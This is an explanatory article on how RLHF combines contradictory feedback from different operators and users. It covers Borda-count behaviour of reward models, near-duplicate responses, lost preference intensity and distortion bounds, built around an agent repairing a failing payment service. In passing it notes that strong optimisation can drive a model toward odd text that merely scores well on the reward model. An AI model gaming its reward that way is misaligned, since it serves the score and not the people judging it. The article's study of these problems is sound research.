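# Aggregating contradictory feedback from different users and operators of one AI model

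## One model, many sources of feedback

A company that builds a large language model usually sells the same model to many customers and keeps training it on feedback about its behaviour. This feedback often conflicts. For example, one organisation rewards an AI agent for fixing a fault without waiting for permission, while another penalises it for doing so. To train one model on both judgements, the company needs a procedure for combining them into a single training target, and the choice of procedure determines how much each organisation's judgement counts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent work that studies such procedures using social choice theory, the mathematics of voting and other collective decisions.

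### Who gives feedback, and in what form

The developer is the company that trains the model and decides which feedback enters training. An operator is an organisation that builds a product or internal tool on the model and sets its instructions. A user is a person who works with the model through an operator's product or the developer's own. For example, a bank that gives its engineers a coding agent is an operator, and the engineers are its users. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) makes the same distinctions for Anthropic's model Claude, but the terms are not standard. OpenAI uses "developer" for what Anthropic calls an operator.

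Much of the feedback in the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), comes from people whom the developer pays to judge responses. They either pick the better of two responses to the same request or score a single response from 1 to 5. Developers mostly train on the comparisons, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. Even when judges mark how much better one response is, training often keeps only which one they preferred. The preferred response may still be bad, because the judge compared it with only one alternative.

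The developer also gives feedback by writing policies. One example is Anthropic's constitution, which Askell and Carlsmith describe as crucial to how the company trains Claude. Operators write policies on a smaller scale, such as a rule that an agent may never touch a certain database. They can also send the developer records of which changes their reviewers accepted.

Users mostly give feedback without meaning to, while trying to get something done. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates the users of coding agents, sorts their reactions into four kinds: correcting the agent, rejecting what it did or proposed, interrupting it, and redirecting it to a different approach. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed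 back or interrupted on half of their prompts. Across all agents, only 59% of the code produced reached the users' finished work. Deleting code is also a form of feedback, though it doesn't include a reason. The sessions come from public repositories, so they will include little work on private code, such as a bank's internal systems.

### The example: repairing a failing system

Suppose someone asks an agent to repair a failing system, say a payment service that has begun to drop requests. The agent has four ways to go about it:

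- A: make changes without asking
- B: ask before every change
- C: ask only before changes that nobody can undo
- D: stop and hand over written instructions for a person to carry out

Start-ups rank these A, C, D, B. Banks rank them B, C, D, A.

Both rankings make sense, and both put C second. A start-up with three engineers loses more from an hour of downtime than from a botched fix that it can roll back. It puts B last because approval requests tie up a person without letting them get on with the work, whereas D at least lets someone do it. A bank has to name the person responsible for each change. B meets that requirement, D comes close, and A breaks the bank's rules.

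The two rankings are invented, and real customers' preferences would be less tidy, but people do differ on this question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise may just be people finding the setting. Anthropic also used Claude to classify the actions agents took through its API, and estimated that only 0.8% looked irreversible. If that estimate is right, an agent following C would seldom interrupt anyone.

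### From judgements to changed behaviour

The standard way to turn feedback into behaviour has three steps. First, the developer collects records, each containing a request, the response a judge chose and the response the judge rejected. For an agent, the "response" may be an action or a series of actions.

In the second step the developer trains a reward model on those records. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook, describes the usual design: take a language model and attach a final layer that puts out a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

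$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

With a score of 2 for A and 1 for B, the probability that the judge chooses A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters. Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave the judge's choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

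If judges prefer A to B in 60 of 100 comparisons and B to A in the other 40, the best-fitting difference in scores under the formula is $\ln(60/40)$, about 0.41. The same difference could come from 100 judges who were all nearly indifferent but leaned slightly towards A, or from 60 start-ups that were certain A was better and 40 banks that were certain B was.

The third step changes the model itself. It produces responses to fresh requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring responses more likely. Left unchecked, this can drag the model a long way from where it started, into odd text that happens to score well. So developers traditionally subtract a penalty, and the quantity they maximise is

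$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this step, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The constant $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives what the ideal result of this trade-off looks like: multiply each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescale so that everything sums to one.

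That result means that when judges are divided, training can exaggerate the majority's preference. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to do A or B, ignoring other options, and the score difference is 0.41, as in the sixty–forty split. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model does A 60% of the time, matching the judges' split. With $\beta = 0.1$, it does A about 98% of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn that the same amplification can make an error in combining judgements large in behaviour even if it looks minor in the scores.

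Current practice has moved towards weaker penalties. Lambert notes that several 2026 recipes for training agents, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop this penalty altogether. That may do little harm where the reward comes from an automatic check such as "the tests pass", which is harder to game than a reward model and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. With a reward model built on split opinions, and no penalty, the ideal solution puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, however narrow its lead. The 98% illustrates this pull and is not a forecast, because real training runs stop short of the ideal, and Lambert cites evidence that reinforcement learning tends to stay near the starting model even without a penalty.

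### Four reasons for a contradiction

Suppose the developer has two feedback records for the same request, one showing a preference for response A over B and the other for B over A. This contradiction could have arisen in quite different ways.

One of the judges may simply have been wrong. For example, an engineer may have approved a change without noticing that it deleted a table of customer records. The standard remedy is to collect more judgements so that the errors cancel, which works if errors are independent and most judges are right. Neither condition is safe to assume with agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session where one permission request had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, and the figure fell to about 5% among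 those who had already clicked through 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing for an automatic check to replace such requests, but an effect this large is hard to dismiss. A majority vote among those testers would have approved the command. When most judges err in the same direction, more votes of the same kind would only add confidence in the wrong answer, so the remedy is to improve the conditions in which people judge or to check their judgements against what happened afterwards. The finding also counts against B as a safeguard, because people tire when an agent asks them before every change.

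The two judges may instead both be competent but have different tastes. Two start-ups with near-identical systems may disagree about A and C because one team hates interruptions and the other finds them reassuring. Neither team is mistaken, so more evidence would not bring them to agree. It is more sensible to offer a setting that lets each team choose. If there has to be one default, picking the more popular option does little harm beyond annoying the others somewhat.

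The disagreement can also come from the judges' situations. One judge was looking at a test server that anyone could rebuild in ten minutes, and the other at a ledger of account balances. If the two traded places, their answers might well swap too. A bank's engineer working on a hobby project at the weekend probably wants A. The training data is missing the kind of system that is failing, and once the request states it, the two records no longer contradict each other. Averaging them would be an error, because the resulting answer would fit neither system.

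The remaining disagreements are real conflicts of interest. Suppose the start-up's product runs on a payment service it shares with the bank. An immediate, unapproved change would get the start-up back online, but if the change duplicated payments, the bank would bear the loss. Both sides can know every fact and judge soundly, and still want opposite things. Separate settings don't help because there is only one service to repair. Either someone with authority has to decide or the two have to bargain, and no amount of feedback will show who has that authority. Published rules of precedence settle some such conflicts. For example, OpenAI's 2024 rules put the operator's instruction above the user's, but that doesn't settle this case because the start-up and the bank are both operators.

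The reward model cannot distinguish these cases because its input lacks the information that separates them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) gave the name "hidden context" to anything that affects the feedback but that the reward model does not receive. The obvious example is the judge's identity. Hidden context also includes facts available to the judge but not to the model, lapses in the judge's reasoning, and the standard the judge was applying, as when a developer merges comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness.

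In their notation, a judge's satisfaction is $u(a, z)$, where $a$ is the response and $z$ is the hidden context, and the reward model has to give each $a$ a single score without using $z$. Their example is a chatbot that advises pupils on applying to university. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains slightly, but the pupils who needed the grant to afford university lose a great deal, and the training data doesn't distinguish their votes from anyone else's. In the repair example, $z$ is "start-up" or "bank", and omitting it from the data produces the sixty–forty split above.

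Ordinary reward modelling, as Halpern and colleagues put it, treats judges as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. This assumption fairly describes honest, scattered mistakes, but it is false for the other three causes of conflict, which are the ones that arise with the start-ups and the banks.

### Shared weights and separate memories

Whether contradictory feedback has to be resolved depends on where what the model learns from it is stored. Every customer's request runs through the same weights. If a start-up and a bank send requests that read alike, the model has the same probabilities of choosing A, B, C or D for both, so training on their feedback must settle on one set of probabilities. Choosing A and B half the time each would be one such set, but a poor one, because it would leave the bank with unapproved changes in about half of its incidents.

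Some developers now run this loop on live products. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its model Composer. In a cycle of about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from sessions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it. An edit rejected at one company can therefore change how the agent behaves for every other company by the same evening. Cursor is also exploring versions of the model for particular organisations, which would reduce the effect of one company's feedback on the others.

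The alternative is to leave the model's weights unchanged and store each operator's lessons in its own instructions, settings or memory. If the bank's file contains "ask before every change" and the start-up's contains "go ahead", the two don't need to be reconciled. Administrators already do this with product settings. In Anthropic's account, the company Garner Health used a central setting to switch all 550 of its employees to automatic approval without changing anyone else's agent. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version that turns a user's corrections into written rules, each with a stated scope and exceptions, and revises them when later corrections disagree.

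Agents do not reliably follow the rules in their context. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 19 coding tasks drawn from real corrections, with 29 points to check. Without any record of the earlier corrections, the agents complied on 32% of the points. Placing all the rules in the agent's context raised that to 55%, and adding explicit criteria and checks during the work raised it to 70%. The test is small, but a bank could not accept 70% compliance with a rule about unapproved changes. It would want software outside the model to block the change until a person approves it.

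Separate memories also start empty. A bank that has just signed up and written no instructions gets the default behavior of the shared weights, and so does an established customer whose rules do not cover the incident at hand. The developer also used feedback from everyone to train into those weights how readily the model obeys an operator's instructions.

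## How a single reward model turns contradictory feedback into a vote

A reward model gives each response one score, regardless of who is asking. If its training data come from judges who want different things, the scores have to combine their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often, on average, voters prefer it to the other options. Developers get this rule whether or not they intended to use it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes the same pattern across machine learning, where choosing a loss function amounts to choosing a way of combining people's preferences.

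### The Borda theorem

Suppose a request has $m$ possible responses, and let $p(a \succ b)$ be the share of judges who prefer $a$ to $b$. The Borda count of a response is its average win rate:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a \succ b)$$

The theorem states that the trained model scores $a$ above $b$ exactly when $\mathrm{BC}(a) > \mathrm{BC}(b)$.

The proof is short. Training adjusts the scores until no small change would reduce the loss. Differentiating the loss with respect to the score of $a$, and setting the result to zero, gives

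$$\sum_{b\neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}} = \sum_{b\neq a} p(a\succ b)$$

The left side adds up the win rates that the formula predicts for $a$, and the right side adds up the win rates that the judges produced. So the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average win rate, even if they get individual pairs wrong. If we also count each response as winning half the time against itself, every response faces the same opponents, so a higher score always means a higher predicted average. The response with the higher average win rate must therefore have the higher score.

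This argument assumes unlimited data, so that the shares $p(a \succ b)$ are known exactly, and it assumes that training can raise one response's score without changing any other. Real reward models satisfy neither condition. The simple version above also assumes that judges compare every pair equally often. Halpern and colleagues give a version without that assumption, in which a response's win rate is an average weighted by how often each opponent appears. Developers usually draw the responses from a language model, so a response's win rate depends most on how it compares with what that model tends to write.

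Halpern and colleagues trace the balance equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that a single set of true strengths had generated the results, so they had no conflict between judges to resolve. Anderson and colleagues published something close to the modern theorem in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to hidden context, where $p(a \succ b)$ is an average over judges whose differences do not appear in the model's data.

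They also checked it on an invented problem whose options are numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, every judge's satisfaction equals the number. From 0.8 upwards, half of the judges get twice the number and the other half get nothing, so the highest numbers are still the best on average. But 0.9, for example, beats almost every other option for half the judges and loses to almost every other option for the rest, so its win rate is only about half. The model's learned scores closely followed the win rates and departed from the average satisfaction.

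*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. This probably offers a divided set of customers little protection. When only one person labels a pair, that person's choice counts as the majority, and if 40% of evaluators work at banks, a bank employee would supply the label 40% of the time.

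### The vote in the repair example

Start-ups rank the four ways of repairing a system A, C, D, B, and banks rank them B, C, D, A. If start-ups supply 60% of the comparisons and banks 40%, A wins 60% of its comparisons against each rival, because start-ups rank it first and banks rank it last. C wins 40% against A, 60% against B, and 100% against D, which both groups rank below it. C's average win rate is therefore 2.0 divided by 3, or 0.67.

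| Average win rate | 60% start-ups, 40% banks | 70% start-ups, 30% banks | 60% and 40%, without D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: act without asking | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B: ask before every change | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| C: ask before irreversible changes | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| D: hand over instructions | 0.33 | 0.33 | – |
| Highest score | C | A | A |

When the judges split 60% to 40%, C gets the highest score even though 60% of them prefer A to C. The best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for C, 0.32 for A, −0.32 for B and −0.53 for D. The formula uses these scores to predict that 55% of judges prefer C to A, but only 40% do. No four scores could match all six pairs, and fitting the averages makes the prediction for this pair less accurate.

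When start-ups supply 70% of the comparisons and banks supply 30%, the reward model ranks A first despite the banks' feedback. C's average stays at 0.67 for any mix of the two groups, because a gain against A or B is offset by an equal loss against the other. So A wins once start-ups supply more than two-thirds of the comparisons, B wins once banks supply more than two-thirds, and C wins anywhere in between. These shares count comparisons rather than customers, so a start-up that sends ten times as much feedback as a bank gets ten times the weight.

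C looks like a rather good compromise in this example. Both groups rank it second, and it spares the banks unapproved changes that nobody can undo. Someone who thinks a developer should avoid imposing anybody's last choice would pick C too. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring the response that no group strongly objects to, but also report the classic criticism that this rewards bland options over distinctive ones.

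C wins because of its easy victories over D, which is harder to defend. If D is removed, A wins at the same 60% to 40% split, although no judge has changed their mind about A, B or C. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a smaller example, in which five people choose a colour. Three rank them blue, red, green and two rank them red, green, blue. Red wins 7 comparisons and blue wins 6, so Borda picks red even though the majority ranks blue first. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two.

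Before training, some developers collect several judgements on each pair, keep the majority's answer and discard the rest. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent training efforts do this, and that it replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. With start-ups at 60% and banks at 40%, A wins three contests, C two, D one and B none. This is the same as the start-ups' ranking, and nothing in the data reflects the banks' 40%.

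The majority labels also hide how close the contests were, since a bare majority for A would produce the same labels as near-unanimity. Because each pair now looks like a 100–0 result, the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart. Only a penalty on large scores or stopping training early keeps the scores finite. In this case, taking the majority label changes the agent's default from C to A, though an engineer could easily regard it as routine data cleaning.

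### Near-duplicate responses

In practice, a language model generates the list of options. Borda's dependence on that list therefore matters more than it would if someone had chosen the options carefully, because the model tends to produce the same few ideas in many wordings.

In the earlier 70–30 split, A wins with 0.70 against 0.67 for C. If the candidates include two versions of D, with the same instructions laid out differently, C beats both every time and its average rises to 3.0 divided by 4, or 0.75. A's average stays at 0.70, so C wins. The agent's behaviour changes because the sample contains a second copy of an option that both groups rank third.

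In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that standard reward modelling has this weakness in general. Adding a response almost identical to an existing one can substantially shift the scores of other responses, however close the copy is. In their example, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, responded to the request "Describe Paris" and played three types of judge, who valued food, art and romance differently. A reward model trained on the original comparisons scored descriptions about romance highest. After the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions about art scored highest.

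Their remedy weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it, so near-duplicates share the weight that one response would have had. If the two versions of D count half each, C's average in the example goes back to 0.67 and A wins again. In the Paris experiment, the weighted method gave each topic roughly the same scores with and without the duplicates.

The method requires someone to decide which responses are close. Procaccia and colleagues measured the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. This could go wrong for an agent, because two repair plans that differ by a single command may have almost the same embedding, even if that command deletes a table. The Paris test also used simulated judges and only one question. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how often duplicates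 cause trouble in real training data.

Because the result depends on irrelevant options, a judge can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. This problem becomes serious when developers train on live feedback.

### Comparisons discard intensity

The Pell Grant example from the first section shows a different loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that perhaps 80% of the pupils using the chatbot come from high-income families. To put illustrative numbers on the stakes, suppose that information about the grant costs each of those pupils 1 unit of satisfaction, because it wastes their time, and gives the other 20% a gain of 10 units. The average effect is

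$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 10 = +1.2$$

The pupils are better off on average if the chatbot mentions the grant. But each comparison records only which answer a pupil preferred, so the vote goes 80 to 20 against mentioning it. With just these two responses, the one that leaves the grant out scores higher by $\ln(80/20)$, about 1.39.

If the gain for low-income pupils were 2 units instead of 10, the average would be −0.4, and leaving the information out would be right. But the comparisons would be identical, so no training method could distinguish the two situations using this data alone.

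Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method using only comparisons can always recover the order of responses by average satisfaction, even with unlimited data. The proof uses two responses and two equally common types of judge. The first response gives every judge a satisfaction of 0. In one case, the second response gives half of the judges 3 and the other half −1, for an average of 1. In the other case, it gives them 1 and −3, for an average of −1. Judges split 50–50 between the responses in both cases, so a method that uses only the comparisons must produce the same scores for both and will be wrong in at least one.

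Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a judge with a weak preference picks the less preferred response fairly often, and a judge with a strong one almost never does. Procaccia and colleagues proved that when judges differ, any method's scores can still be arbitrarily far from the judges' average, even with only two judges, two responses and unlimited comparisons. The formula's curve flattens at the ends, so a judge with a score difference of 10 and a judge with a difference of 100 both choose their preferred response practically every time.

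A reward model can rank one option first even when another has both the highest average utility and majority support. In another of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, option $a$ gives 10 units to 60% of judges and nothing to the rest. Option $b$ gives 3 units to 90% of judges and 1 unit to the rest, while option $c$ gives everyone 2. Option $a$ has the highest average, at 6, and beats each rival by 60% to 40%. But $b$ wins the Borda count because it gets 90% of the votes against $c$, so the reward model ranks $b$ first.

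The Borda count uses only the order in which each judge ranks the options, not how much each option satisfies the judge. A bank that would break the law by allowing A can only rank it last, which carries the same weight as a start-up ranking B last because it finds B tedious.

One advantage is that customers can't gain influence by exaggerating their complaints. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging satisfaction also assumes that a unit of satisfaction means the same for a bank as for a start-up, which nobody knows how to check.

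The loss of intensity is also harmless in many ordinary cases. The same paper proves that preference training ranks responses by average satisfaction if the variation between judges follows the same random pattern for every response and that pattern meets mild conditions. Scattered errors by careless judges might come close to this, but the split between start-ups and banks doesn't, because the variation is large for A and B and small for C. The worst-case loss of satisfaction from the vote, which researchers call distortion, requires a separate calculation.

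### Overruling everyone

When a reward model can set each response's score independently, Borda at least respects unanimity. If every judge prefers $a$ to $b$, then $a$ does at least as well as $b$ against every other response and beats $b$ directly, so its average win rate is higher. But real reward models calculate all their scores from shared weights, so raising one score moves others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model restricted in this way can rank a response below one that every judge likes less.

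They studied the simplest restriction, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. To apply their construction to the repair example, suppose the features are how fast the agent acts and how many progress updates it posts. Start-ups like both equally. Banks dislike speed and don't care about updates. The data consist of comparisons among three responses, with speeds of 2, 1 and 0 and updates of 1, 1 and 0. Start-ups rank them in that order, and banks rank them in reverse.

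If start-ups are the majority, the best fit spaces the three scores evenly, with the fastest on top. A positive weight on speed and no weight on updates does this perfectly. Now add a response that is very slightly slower than the slowest one and posts slightly more updates. Start-ups prefer it because the updates outweigh the delay, and banks prefer it because it is slower. The reward model looks only at speed, so it gives the new response the lower score. To keep the new response from upsetting the fit, the full proof adds a slightly shifted copy of all three originals. (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof but note that correcting it leaves the theorem standing.)

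Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on how large the model's weights can grow. Contradictory judgements create this limit because they make large score differences in either direction increase the loss. Within the limit, training favours the comparisons that reduce the loss most, which are those that are common or involve big differences in features. A tiny difference that everyone agrees on therefore has little influence. They show that the same thing can happen with a single judge if the weights have a fixed maximum size, so disagreement matters here only because it creates the limit.

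Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible formulas, when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or the output of a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Switching to majority labels doesn't solve the problem either, since Ge and colleagues proved that every weighted-sum method that uses only majorities must sometimes break unanimity. Better-balanced data does help, at least in theory. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under suitable assumptions, weighted sums respect unanimity when the comparisons point equally in all directions of the feature space and involve differences of equal size. No real feedback is this balanced, but developers could bring it closer by choosing which comparisons to collect or by reweighting the ones they have.

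These proofs show what can happen but not how often. Nasipuri and colleagues measured the frequency on data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of people deliberated with help from an AI system. In each of its 2,710 elections, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. The researchers sampled 500 elections at a time, represented each statement by 768 features and fitted a weighted sum of those features with the Bradley–Terry loss. The fitted model reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five people agreed and 22.71% of the pairs on which only a majority agreed.

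Most developers would have more pressing problems than a 2% failure rate on unanimous pairs. The 23% rate is more striking, but the restricted formula may not explain all of it, because Borda reverses some majorities even when scores are unrestricted. Nasipuri and colleagues also fitted the same features with a method designed to respect agreed rankings, and it reversed 0.44% of the unanimous pairs and 1.72% of the others. So the features could express nearly all of these preferences, but minimizing the loss produced a different fit. The comparison uses the same rankings for fitting and testing, so it shows what a formula can express but not how it would rank new statements.

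Both the theory and the experiment hold the features fixed. The failure may be rarer when a developer trains the whole language model along with its final layer, which gives the model more freedom.

### From a small lead to a fixed habit

The responses customers get depend on both the reward model's scores and how hard the developer trains the agent to maximise them. At 60% to 40%, C's score is about 0.22 higher than A's. Suppose the agent starts out equally likely to choose each of the four options. With the penalty constant $\beta$ at 1, the ideal trained model picks C 39% of the time, A 31%, B 17% and D 13%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it picks C 90% of the time and A 10%, and almost never picks B or D. With no penalty, it always picks C. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that full optimisation ends with the response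 that has the best average ranking, even if a majority prefers another response to every alternative.

Without a penalty, the ideal agent's choice switches abruptly at the two-thirds threshold. It chooses C in every incident when start-ups supply 66% of the comparisons, but A in every incident, including those at banks, when they supply 67%. Close to the threshold, the choice could depend on which customers happened to respond that month.

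The starting model also matters, because training multiplies its existing probabilities. If the agent begins by choosing A nine times as often as C, even with $\beta$ at 0.1 it ends up choosing the two about equally often. So a compromise can win the vote and still be chosen less often than its score suggests.

Researchers use the term "preference collapse" for the narrowing of a model's output during this step. Halpern and colleagues survey studies in which preference training reduced the diversity of responses and amplified majority views. A related complaint is that the output becomes bland. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that pooling preferences draws models towards a "synthetic center" that represents no actual group. It cites a finding that ChatGPT's cultural profile matched no real population.

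In their own test, Bao and colleagues gave four current models 91 prompts involving conflicting goals, disagreement between legitimate parties or missing information. They judged whether each of the 364 responses recognised the difficulty and handled it suitably. Only 13.7% did so fully, or 27.2% counting partial successes. Some of the failed responses presented the mainstream position as though it were the only one. This is weak evidence about aggregation, because they wrote the prompts to be difficult and didn't compare models before and after preference training. The models could have picked up this habit from ordinary text earlier in training.

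The vote is only one of at least three possible causes of narrow or bland output. Optimisation also narrows output, even when nobody disagrees. If a single judge is nearly indifferent between two phrasings and picks the first 60% of the time, the resulting score difference is the same as from a 60–40 split between start-ups and banks. Strong optimisation then almost eliminates the second phrasing.

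Judges may also share a taste for familiar text. If people at both start-ups and banks slightly prefer wording they have seen before, conventional responses win under Borda, majority labels and any other rule that favours what everyone prefers. Optimisation then strengthens the preference. Training a separate reward model for each group would not prevent this either.

Aggregation affects which response an agent settles on. Suppose a developer trains one agent on the start-ups' feedback, another on the banks' and a third on the pool, all without a penalty. In the running example, the first always chooses A, the second always B and the third always C. All three are equally narrow, but only the third shows the effect of pooling, because neither group's own feedback would have produced C. A drop in diversity after training is therefore weak evidence about whether a minority lost out. To isolate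 the vote's effect, an experiment would have to compare pooled training with training on each group separately, under equally strong optimisation. Neither Halpern and colleagues' survey nor Bao and colleagues' test reports such a comparison, so how much of the drop is due to aggregation remains uncertain. Optimisation and shared tastes probably explain much of the repetitive phrasing that users notice, since people seldom have opposed interests in how a sentence reads. The vote is a more likely cause where customers want incompatible things, as they do about permission to change a live system.

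The distinction affects which remedy makes sense. Halpern and colleagues mention proposals that keep the single reward model but limit how strongly training optimizes for its scores. These should restore some variety, which is welcome if the task is to write a story, but they don't change the ranking of A, B, C and D. Variety could even be worse for the agent at a bank, because with $\beta$ at 0.1 the agent would still make unapproved changes in one incident out of ten.

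## How much satisfaction is lost, and what other voting rules do

The response that wins the vote inside an ordinary reward model may not be the best one on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much satisfaction judges can lose this way using distortion, a quantity adapted from voting theory. It is based on a ratio: the highest average satisfaction that any single policy could give the judges, divided by the average satisfaction that the training method gives them. A policy is a set of probabilities for choosing each response. The distortion is the largest value this ratio can reach across all possible populations of judges, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that some population would get only half of the average satisfaction possible.

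### The loss no rule can avoid

Gölz and colleagues put satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that each judge follows a personal Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(u_a-u_b)}}$$

Here $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the judge's satisfaction with the two responses, and $s$ is the sharpness of the judge's choices. With $s = 5$, a judge picks the better response 99% of the time when the satisfactions are 1 and 0, but only 62% of the time when they are 0.1 and 0. In the older theory, where judges always pick the response they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly, Borda's distortion is infinite.

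If each person gives only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

This is 1.08 for $s=1$, 2.53 for $s=5$ and 5.0 for $s=10$. The loss grows with sharpness because sharper choices reveal less about how strongly a judge feels.

The proof uses a case with one excellent response among many ordinary ones. With $s=5$, suppose the excellent response gives 20% of judges a satisfaction of 1 and the other 80% a satisfaction of 0. Each ordinary response gives the 20% a satisfaction of 0 and the 80% a satisfaction of 0.1. The minority almost always votes for the excellent response and the majority leans mildly against it, so it wins about half of its comparisons. The ordinary responses also split evenly among themselves. Since every pair in the data is split about evenly, no rule can find the response that averages 0.20 among the many that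 average 0.08. The Pell Grant example has the same structure.

If each person gives several comparisons, a rule might identify the minority from patterns in each person's answers. The bound still applies to any rule that gives little probability to a response that loses to all the others, including Borda and most rules that people consider reasonable.

### How far RLHF falls short

Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, RLHF picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is then at most the square of the bound above, or 6.4 for $s=5$, and at least about $s$ when $s$ is large. RLHF therefore does worse than the best possible rule, but not disastrously.

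They get a much worse result when the developer limits how far the model may move, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Consider three responses, x, y and z, again with $s=5$:

| | 97% of judges | 3% of judges | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| z | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |

Suppose z appears in the comparisons about 150 times as often as x or y. Judges then see x and y almost only against z, and both nearly always lose. But y wins 3.6% of the time, because a few judges strongly favor it, and x wins 3.2%, so the reward model scores y above x. This would do no harm if the model could learn to produce z. But if the model starts out almost never producing z, the KL limit prevents it from learning to, and training moves it from x to y. The judges end up with less than a sixth of the satisfaction x would have given them. With $s=10$, satisfaction in a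 population built the same way is lower by a factor of about 500. In general the loss grows exponentially with $s$.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces this exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses that judges compare and the responses that the starting model produces. It studies RLHF with clipped rewards, where the developer caps how extreme a score can be. In a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion grows roughly as $s \times B$, where $B$ is a bound on the logarithm of the mismatch. For a response that is a hundred times as common in the comparisons as in the model's output, that logarithm is only $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. If the two distributions match, RLHF's distortion is proportional to $s$, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. The paper's summary concludes that RLHF doesn't usually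 break down simply because users have diverse preferences.

The two results are compatible. Both assume Bradley–Terry judges and measure average satisfaction. Gölz and colleagues let the comparisons differ from the model's output in the most damaging way, and they leave open the case where the two match. Oko and colleagues limit the difference and clip the rewards. The exponential example also needs z to start out far rarer than one in a million. At one in a million, training would use part of its KL allowance to make z more likely, and the judges would recover much of the lost satisfaction.

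The source of the comparisons therefore matters a good deal to a developer. If judges compare pairs sampled from the model about to be trained, the reassuring result is the relevant one. Comparisons reused from an older model, or bought from someone who used a different model, may involve responses very different from those the developer's model would produce. Gölz and colleagues also show that the satisfaction lost under RLHF can have no limit if the developer's choice of the first response in a pair affects the choice of the second. They give the example of public leaderboards, which show new and highly ranked models more often.

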